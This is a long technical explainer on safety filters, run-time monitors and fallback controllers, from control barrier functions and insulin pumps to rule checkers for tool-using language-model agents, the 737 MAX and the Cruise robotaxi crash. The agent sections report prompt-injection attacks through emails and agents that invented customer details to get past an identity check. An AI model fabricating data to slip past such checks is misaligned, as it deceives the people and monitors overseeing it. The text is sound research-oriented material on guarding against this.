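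One run can't show how much people disagree in general, or whether the disagreement here came from the run, the instructions or these three annotators. The instructions certainly contributed. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and Modgil discarded that attempt and asked for another with a clearer brief. The agent eventually fixed the bug without help. In a run like that, it may be best not to intervene at all, and the annotators were perhaps marking places where the work looked clumsy.

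The paper has an erratum about its other main result. Modgil tested triggers based on a simulated "frustration" score, which rose past the threshold and stayed there, so the triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions in five runs. The first version of the paper attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovery. In fact, the score could only rise, because the code that should have lowered it over time never ran and the program that read the agents' behaviour had no rule that could register a recovery. The erratum leaves the firing rates and the annotators' results unchanged, but the persistently high score is not evidence about agents.

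*Failure as a Process* reports much better agreement, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.78 and 0.94 for its main labels. But its annotators corrected a shared draft written by a language model, which would make their answers more alike. They were also asked where a failed run went wrong, which is easier to judge in hindsight than when somebody should have stepped in.

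Impulse control suggests a reason people could disagree about when to intervene without any of them being far wrong. Near the edge of the inaction region, acting is almost as good as waiting, so intervening at any of several neighbouring steps may work about equally well. HiSentinel's results fit this. On a separate set of failed coding runs, it found the exact step of the earliest decisive error only 10% of the time and came within one step about 16% of the time, yet agents completed more tasks with it than without it.

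When the chance to intervene ends abruptly, as it does for a diving aircraft or a command that deletes files, a small error in timing can decide the outcome. A designer can check whether an agent's run is like this by replaying it and intervening at a different step each time, as Zhang and colleagues did in ALFWorld. If the success rate hardly changes, the exact timing matters little. If it drops sharply at some step, the trigger has to fire before that step, even if that means more false alarms.

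## Safety constraints that limit which actions are allowed

The triggers described so far depend on how an intervention's gains compare with its losses, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. For a few outcomes, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or an agent wiping a home directory, designers often want a limit, called a *safety constraint*, that applies however large the gain. A *safety filter* enforces this constraint by checking each proposed action and changing only those that would violate it. The designer no longer has to estimate the value of intervening at every step, but must work out in advance which actions keep the system within the limit.

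### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which is worth 10 but has a 4% chance of a collision, or a slow route, which is worth 7 and has no chance of one. If the designer subtracts a penalty λ for each collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.04λ on average, and the robot takes it whenever λ is below 75. A penalty of 100 therefore keeps the robot on the slow route. But if customers start paying double, the fast route is worth 16 after the penalty and the slow route 14, so the robot switches to the fast one. A rule against any route with a chance of collision would keep it on the slow route however much customers paid.

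The standard way to put a limit into a learning problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward *r* for each step. The constrained version adds a cost *c* for each step and a budget *d*:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*

Here E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Learning algorithms often solve the problem in its Lagrangian form,

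*L*(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*] − λ·(E[Σ γᵗ *c*] − *d*)

by looking for the policy π that makes *L* as large as possible and the λ ≥ 0 that makes it as small as possible. In practice, the algorithm raises λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under budget. So λ is still a penalty, but the budget determines its size. If customers pay double, λ doubles too, and the collision rate stays where it was.

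A budget on the average still permits individual violations. If the robot's budget is a 1% collision rate, its best policy is to take the fast route on a quarter of its trips. This averages 7.75 per trip and uses the whole budget, which means about ten collisions in every thousand trips and a known 4% risk on each fast one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to the constrained formulation for this reason. It instead requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero, which is the same as a budget of zero when costs can't be negative.

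### Safe sets

To keep the probability of failure at zero, a controller has to avoid states that make failure inevitable, as well as the failures themselves. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a wall 10 metres away can't avoid crashing if its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second squared, because it needs 25 metres to stop. A useful *safe set* excludes this state as well as the crash.

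Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a safe set by a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A controller keeps the system safe if every run that starts in the set stays in it. (The technical term is *forward invariance*.) For some sets no such controller exists. "At least 10 metres from the wall" is one, because a fast car 11 metres away is in the set and can't stay there. For the car, a suitable function is

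*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*)

where *D* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the strongest braking available. The second term is the stopping distance, so *h* is the distance the car has to spare.

In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, a system stays in such a set exactly when *h* is never falling at the edge. That condition does not limit how fast the car may approach the edge. Forbidding *h* from falling anywhere would be too strict, because a car 500 metres from the wall would have to brake at full force whenever it moved closer.

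### A filter for a braking car

*Control barrier functions* take a middle course. The spare distance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If *u* is the car's acceleration, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/*b*)·*u*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ −*b* + α*hb*/*v*

With *v* = 20, *b* = 8 and α = 1 per second, the limit is −8 + 0.4*h*.

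| Distance to the wall | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | A driver who wants to coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | +2 m/s² | may coast |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | may just coast |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | gets gentle braking |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | gets full braking |

The filter applies the permitted acceleration closest to the one the driver or main controller commanded. At 40 metres, it replaces coasting with braking at 2, but leaves the command unchanged if the driver is already braking at 3. When a system has several controls, such as steering and braking, the computer finds the smallest total change to the commands by solving a short optimisation problem many times a second.

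The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. For a vehicle coasting at 20 metres a second, the filter first overrides at 65 metres if α is 0.5 and at 35 metres if α is 2. As α grows, the filter approaches the last-moment rule of the F-16's ground collision system. A higher α leads to fewer overrides but leaves less room for error.

Ames and colleagues review the proof that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the condition keeps the system in the safe set. The reverse holds for a closed, bounded set with a well-behaved edge. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, *h* satisfies the condition for some choice of α, which is in general a curve and not a single number. A controller obeying the condition also pushes the system back if a gust or a sensor error knocks it out of the set, provided the controls have strength in reserve. The car's brakes have none at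 the edge of the set, where the car is already braking as hard as it can, so a cautious designer would set *b* somewhat below the brakes' actual limit.

The proof assumes the equations are right. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the car is exactly 40 metres from the wall, a filter that still assumes braking of 8 is possible will call for only 2, and the car will hit the wall unless someone brakes harder at once. The equations for aircraft are well tested, so aircraft are a natural place to try the method. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

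### Reachability, prediction and shields

Someone still has to find *h*, which for most machines is much harder to write down than a stopping distance. *Reachability analysis* computes the safe set instead. The designer starts with the set of failure states, adds every state from which the system might enter that set at the next step whatever the controller does, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so a filter built on it overrides as few actions as any safe filter can. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With a hundred values for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states and one with six has a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Neural networks can approximate the safe set for larger systems, but they don't guarantee safety.

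A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing the whole set. Before each action, it simulates what would happen if the system took the action and then followed a simple fallback, such as braking to a stop. It allows the action only if the simulation ends in a state already known to be safe. The system therefore always has a tested way out from wherever it is. If the car's filter makes a decision every tenth of a second, it can allow coasting down to 27 metres, because the car would then have 25 metres left in which to stop. The barrier filter with α = 1 steps in at 45 metres. (How to design the fallback, and when to switch to it for good, is a separate problem.)

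*Shields* suit rules that are easier to state in logic than in physics, such as "once the door opens, the arm may not move until it has closed". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, shows how to build a shield automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a notation for the order in which things must happen. The method uses a simplified model of the surroundings, with a finite number of states, to work out which actions always leave some way to keep obeying the rules. The shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that it requires an approximate model, available in advance, of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

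| Filter | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees if that is correct | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable *h* | The system stays in the chosen safe set | Finding *h* |
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and the worst disturbances | The same, with the largest possible safe set | Computation beyond about six variables |
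| Predictive filter | A simulator, a fallback and a known safe state | A tested route to that state always exists | Overcautious if the fallback is poor |
| Shield | Logical rules and a finite model | The system never breaks the rules | The model may leave something out |

### Insulin pumps that stop early

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear this kind of filter. They need insulin to stop their blood glucose from rising, but too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure. The first automatic pumps suspended delivery when a sensor's glucose reading fell to a set threshold and the wearer ignored the alarm. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that this makes an episode of low glucose less severe but doesn't prevent it. Insulin keeps working for hours after delivery, so suspending the pump may already be too late to prevent an episode when glucose is still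 just above the threshold, as with the car 10 metres from the wall.

Newer insulin pumps can suspend delivery based on a glucose forecast. According to the review *Severe Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G suspends background insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL above the wearer's low limit and is predicted to be within 20 mg/dL above it in half an hour. With a limit of 60, the pump suspends insulin when the reading is below 130 and the forecast is about 80 or lower. If the wearer does nothing, delivery resumes after two hours at most, because going without insulin is also dangerous. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes another system, Basal-IQ, which can resume delivery as soon as glucose starts to rise. Unlike a stopped car, which can usually stay stopped, a pump can safely suspend insulin only for a limited time.

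Researchers have tested these pumps much more thoroughly than most safety filters. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten were randomised trials. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and supplied equipment or other support for three more.

*Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that pumps that suspend insulin at a threshold reduce the time wearers spend with low glucose, particularly at night. They also reduce moderate to severe episodes, particularly among people who have trouble noticing that their glucose is low. High glucose and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of blood acid when insulin runs short, are infrequent. Another review, *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, concludes that predictive suspension, which acts earlier,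 makes low glucose rarer still.

The number of suspensions is a poor measure of the benefit. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* (Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten adults observed for 20 hours had 59 suspensions, only five of them associated with low glucose. The other 54 did not all prevent low glucose, since some of the forecasts would have been wrong. The researchers had also deliberately raised overnight insulin to make the pumps suspend. The five cases show that the filter can't guarantee that it will prevent low glucose, because it can't remove insulin the pump has already delivered.

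### Do filters cost performance?

Many engineers reasonably expect a safety filter to make a system worse at its job. Designers add margins because their models are imperfect, and each margin forbids some actions that would have been safe. The barrier filter above, for example, ends the car's coasting 18 metres earlier than the predictive filter does. A policy that doesn't account for the filter can also keep proposing the same forbidden action, which makes the machine jerk back and forth between the policy's commands and the filter's. Oh and colleagues cite several studies that observed this chattering.

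They nevertheless prove that a filter doesn't have to reduce performance. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which allows every action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with one that does. If this filter stays on during and after training, the system never leaves the safe set. Any learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems of this kind still does so with the filter on, and the filtered policy earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that obeys the constraint.

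Whatever the policy proposes, the filter outputs only safe actions, so no policy behind it can do better than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy does just as well behind it. The best result possible with the filter therefore equals the best result a safe policy can achieve.

Under the theorem, safety can still reduce the robot's reward. The delivery robot earns 7 per trip behind a perfect filter and could earn 10 without one. The filter loses no reward compared with the best *safe* policy, which is the right comparison for someone who has already accepted the constraint. A critic who wants to know whether the constraint is worth having should compare 7 with 10.

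The result also depends on demanding assumptions. Training must start inside the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the way the world responds may change over time. Above all, the filter must be perfect, which requires knowing the largest safe set exactly. If it forbids some safe actions, the same reasoning shows that the policy can do only as well as the remaining actions allow. The result covers only the long run, not how quickly the policy gets there or what happens if someone adds a filter to a policy that learned without one.

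Oh and colleagues tested the idea with two filters on a simulated car, which had to drive to a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each action followed by braking, and the other used a neural network's estimate of the safe set. They compared the filters with an ordinary learning algorithm whose episodes ended at any violation, and with a standard algorithm for constrained decision processes.

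Over five repetitions, the simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The constrained algorithm had the most violations on the goal task because it learns what to avoid partly by committing violations. Both filtered cars ended up performing at least as well as the others, and the simulating filter also sped up learning on the circling task. Alshiekh and colleagues also found that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments.

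These tests favor filters because a stopped car is safe, the simulator is exact, and the best way to circle stays inside the walls. The ordinary algorithm also lost all future reward when it hit something, so its training already strongly discouraged hitting the walls. The experiments therefore show that a good filter need not hinder learning, but they don't measure how much reward a designer gives up by forbidding high-reward actions.

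### Writing rules for agents that use tools

No equation of motion predicts how a customer will react to an email or what a script will do to a server, so *h* cannot be computed for a language-model agent. However, the agent affects the world mostly through tool calls, and a program can check each call's name and arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, before the call runs.

The simplest rules apply to one tool call at a time. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Updates that narrow the permissions take effect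 automatically, but those that widen them need approval. So if a malicious email tricks the agent into trying to forward the user's inbox, *Progent* blocks the call because nothing in the task required sending email to that address.

Many important rules concern the order of tool calls. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), existing defences mostly check single calls and have no common way to state rules that span several. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Their system, Agent-C, can require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, and require that the order belong to that customer. It checks each call against the record so far and makes the model generate another if the call would break a rule.

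The same command can be harmless at one moment and forbidden the next. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the identical upload command again. The paper's monitor tracks which files contain confidential data, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. It wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, including some in which the agent had opened confidential files while searching a whole disk but hadn't used them.

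Reported effects on task completion differ in direction.

| Rules | Test | Effect on safety | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out: from as many as 79% in a category to 0% in all ten | Safe tasks: 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo (attacks through emails and files) | Successful attacks: 39.9% to 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
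| Kamath and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | Obedience to the rules: 77.4% to 100% | Within the rules: 71.8% to 75.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues, with GPT-5 | Customer service | Obedience to the rules: 83.7% to 100% | Within the rules: 66.1% to 70.6% |

Forbidding some actions can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains how this happens in τ²-bench, a simulation of airline and shop customer service in which the agent must follow a written policy. The airline's booking software carries out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbids. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so the task fails, but no error message appears. Such silent mistakes made up 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

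Four checks read the database before each change and rejected any change that would violate the policy, giving a reason. With the checks, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a check rejected at least one change. The checks added little in the shop simulation, where the software already rejects forbidden requests. The stronger GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

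Nearly all of the benefit came from one check of whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another check was right only 5% of the time. Although the program applied it consistently, it blocked about nineteen acceptable changes for every forbidden one.

### When a blocked agent has nowhere to go

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on the original version of the benchmark. The check in this study was a language model rather than written code, and it reviewed each action and sent rejected ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions and multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. Yet the agents completed at most about 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, barely more than with no check.

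Part of the explanation is that the agents, built on two small models, rarely found a permitted alternative after a rejection. Many also invented customer details to get past the identity check. One tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the software accepted them. The 94% presumably excludes most of these inventions, because otherwise very few tasks with violations could have got through. The researchers recommend a program that would catch them by comparing each identifier with what the customer had supplied. Their check also did not fully constrain the agents, because after three rejections in a row the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs, so it matters little for the results.

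*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to give a blocked agent another way to continue its task. The agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for what it may discover on the way. A proof-checking program then tests whether any path through the plan could break a rule or get stuck, and if one could, the agent repairs the plan. During the task, a monitor checks every call, and a blocked agent can look at the plan for another route. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files and documents.

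| Test | Completed with no filter | Completed with no filter and no violation | Completed with Soteria (never a violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gains on the first two tests are very large. The last row fits less well with the paper's conclusion that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. The agent completed more Toolathlon tasks within the rules but fewer overall, about 8 of the 43 instead of 13. As with the delivery robot, this is a loss only if tasks completed by breaking a rule should count.

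The record of zero violations is also less impressive because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the written rules the researchers used to count violations. They corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. It isn't clear how much the plans contribute. On the airline test with Gemini 3 Flash, plans without the monitor completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% within the rules. Adding the monitor raised the share completed within the rules to 62% and left the total unchanged. The researchers didn't run the same comparison for Opus, where the plans may well matter more. The average cost of an airline task with Opus also rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

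### Rules that no filter can enforce

Some safety rules can't be enforced by blocking actions, however carefully they are written. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a program that must allow or block each action before it happens and can't undo it afterwards. Such a program can enforce a cap on daily payments to each recipient by keeping a running total and blocking any payment that would exceed the cap. It can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, it hasn't yet broken the rule, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm. After the payment, blocking further actions can't make the agent send the confirmation.

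Ray's proof covers a filter that sees only one proposed action at a time. Ray and his colleagues partly avoid this limitation by examining the plan in advance and by checking for outstanding obligations when the agent tries to finish. The second check changes the rule to "do not finish before confirming". That version is enforceable, but an agent that crashes or runs out of time after paying still leaves the payment unconfirmed.

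Rules that depend on meaning raise a different difficulty. Unlike a payment cap, "Never email personal information to an unapproved address" requires a judge to decide what counts as personal information, and any such judge makes mistakes. Ray shows that for a judge with given information, the designer can reduce missed violations only by accepting more needless blocks, and vice versa. The constraint then becomes a risk threshold again and depends on calibration in the same way.

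An agent can insert a malicious line into a file it has permission to edit without breaking any rule about files. Catching that line requires someone or something to read the content and judge it. Sistla and colleagues found that 22% of runs on one set of realistic coding tasks and 28% on another would require this kind of judgment. Anthropic's checking program must also judge whether a user consented to a deletion. A rule against ever deleting the home directory avoids that judgment, but it also blocks the rare user who wants to delete it.

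## Backup controllers, automatic shutdown and safe states

A safety filter corrects individual actions and leaves the main controller in charge. If that controller has failed, or is too complicated to prove safe, a designer may prefer to take control away from it. Control can go to a simpler program, the *fallback*, or the system can shut down. Either option helps only if the system can carry it out safely, starting from the state it is already in.

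### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known arrangement of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the list is always sorted correctly even if the fast program is badly written.

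Flight control is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a command to the control surfaces is correct. Sha's solution is to apply the same test as a predictive safety filter and check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The steps are:

1. The capable but unproven controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out which states the system could reach before the next check.
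3. If the simple controller could recover from all of them, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The capable controller gets control back only when the system is well inside the recoverable region, which prevents chattering between the two controllers.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. It can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, and a monitor checks it every half second. The drone needs 12.5 metres to stop, but a faulty main controller could accelerate at full power until the next check. The drone would then have travelled 5.5 metres and reached 12 metres a second, and would need another 18 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller if fewer than 23.5 metres remain. A simpler backup controller is easier to verify, but if it can brake only half as hard,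 the switch must happen 41.5 metres from the edge, which leaves the main controller less room to operate.

This argument doesn't require the capable controller to work well. According to Sha, designers need to prove that its faults can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly despite the faults they have allowed for. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complicated. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller could handle.

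### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators normally want evidence of how each piece of software was designed and tested. Developers can rarely supply it for a neural network or a part bought from a car supplier. *Run-time assurance*, aviation's version of Simplex, is an alternative. The standards body ASTM published its first standard for the method, F3269, in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. In ASTM (2021), if the "complex function" malfunctions or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, a safety monitor disengages it and starts a "recovery function".

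*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the most useful rule in the standard's second edition. At every speed, height or other condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid flight in those conditions. Run-time assurance keeps the standard of evidence that the complex function would have had to meet, but applies it to the monitor, switch and recovery function, which are simple enough to meet it. A company can then update the complex function with much less recertification.

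The F-16's ground collision system has the best operating record, and ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example. Among newer work, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applied barrier-function filters to the VISTA F-16, and *GURU* (2026) cites spacecraft applications from 2024 and 2025. *GURU* also extends Simplex from a single controller to a hierarchy of learned agents. The agents' fallbacks are validated programs, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, and a rules engine selects which to use.

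These safeguards don't make the learned controller more reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the controller's authority, because complete verification is still not feasible. If the controller is poor, a good monitor may keep the system safe, but it will switch the controller off much of the time.

### Shutdown systems and the hazards of shutting down

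Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used a simpler fallback, automatic shutdown, for decades. When a reading such as temperature or pressure passes a limit, a protective system closes valves, cuts power or inserts neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor. Wassyng and colleagues (2012) report in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* that Canadian regulations require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and that similar rules are common elsewhere.

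One reason to separate the shutdown system from the control system is that a control fault can cause the emergency the shutdown system has to handle. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and a separate shutdown system fails to respond one time in a thousand. An accident should then happen about once in 10,000 years. If a single computer does both jobs, and half of its dangerous failures also disable the shutdown, an accident should happen about once in 20 years. The other reason, which Wassyng and colleagues emphasise, is complexity. Control software has to manage start-up, output and efficiency, and engineers keep revising it. A protective system that only compares a few readings with fixed limits is far easier to get right.

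An overly sensitive automatic shutdown system can make a plant less safe, because shutting down carries its own risks. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 200 just after its chain reaction stops, and that heat has to be removed. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as intended. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and all three melted down. Even an uneventful shutdown strains metal parts as they cool and removes a large power source from the grid. Restarting the plant is also dangerous. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened as workers were restarting a unit.

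Plants reduce both false shutdowns and misses by having several sensors vote. Let *p* be the chance that a sensor signals a shutdown when nothing is wrong, and *q* the chance that it fails to signal one in an emergency, and assume that sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, the chance of a false shutdown is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*², or about 2*p*, and the chance of a miss is *q*², because both sensors must fail. If both sensors must agree, the chance of a false shutdown is *p*² and the chance of a miss is about 2*q*. With three sensors and two votes needed, any of three pairs could be wrong together, so the chance of a false shutdown is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*², and the chance of a miss is about 3*q*².

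| Votes needed | False shutdown | Miss | With *p* = 2%, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | *p* | *q* | 2% and 1% |
| One of two | about 2*p* | *q*² | 4% and 0.01% |
| Two of two | *p*² | about 2*q* | 0.04% and 2% |
| Two of three | about 3*p*² | about 3*q*² | 0.12% and 0.03% |

Two-of-three voting is so common because it misses fewer emergencies and causes fewer needless shutdowns than a single sensor. One-of-two voting misses even fewer emergencies but causes many more needless shutdowns. Suppose *p* is measured over one month, engineers repair any faulty sensor at the end of each month, and a real emergency arises in one month out of a thousand. One-of-two voting is then the better choice only if missing an emergency is about 190,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown.

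The weak point of sensor voting is its assumption that sensors fail independently. According to *GURU*, the main worry in nuclear plants with digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. If just 5% of a sensor's misses come from a fault that affects all the sensors at once, two-of-three voting misses about 0.08% of emergencies instead of 0.03%. One-of-two voting misses about 0.06%, so it loses most of its advantage. Adding more copies of the same sensor would hardly help, because the shared fault would affect them too.

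### One sensor and a repeated override: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It did so when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

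Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first of two crashes that followed. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) traces the fault to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, which made the left and right readings differ by 21 degrees. On 28 October 2018, the evening before the crash, a Lion Air crew took off with this fault. The captain's stall warning ran for the whole flight, and the aircraft kept pitching down. An extra pilot in the cockpit pointed out that it was diving. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the nose went down again when he turned it back on. He switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, he reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings but not the stall warning or the switched-off motor.

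The next crew faced the same fault without an extra pilot or any warning of what had happened. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, then gave control to the first officer without explaining the difficulty. The first officer did not trim enough to counter the next MCAS activations, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after an invalid sensor reading triggered MCAS four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

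MCAS responded to a false alarm of the kind that sensor voting prevents. If it had required both sensors to agree, the working one would have kept it from activating. It would have been roughly twice as likely to miss a real case, but airliners seldom reach angles of attack high enough to need it, and the pilots would still have had a stall warning.

The override was also badly designed for cases where its trigger was wrong. MCAS could push the nose down again soon after the pilots had corrected it, so one bad reading led to a long struggle. Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that the company followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, which the Lion Air crew did not. KNKT found that the assumptions about pilots matched industry guidelines but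 were wrong. It also blamed maintenance failures and poor communication between the pilots, but pilots who did not know they were the fallback can hardly count as coverage in the ASTM sense.

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can overcome its force by pulling back on the control column. The last two changes would limit the damage even if both sensors were wrong.

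### Moving after a crash: the Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise commissioned investigations from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

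| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip causes it to begin slowing down |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops, having dragged her about 20 feet |

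Hard braking was the right intervention for the Cruise robotaxi, although Koopman argues it should have started sooner. The pull-over was a second intervention, and it made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. The car had classified the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic can be sensible. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had finished the manoeuvre. It stopped early because her body was making a wheel slip, not because it had detected a person.

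The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suggests that it should have waited briefly for remote staff, who were watching within five seconds. Staying put has risks too, and people in San Francisco had complained bitterly about Cruise cars blocking the streets. But suppose a stationary car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit during a short wait, and that such a crash would be as bad as dragging someone. Moving at once is then justified only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit an object it can't identify has far too little information to put the chance that low.

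Fallback manoeuvres are also hard to test on real cases. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, this was the first time in over five million miles that a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that it was recalling the software on 950 vehicles because a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

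### When no safe state is at hand

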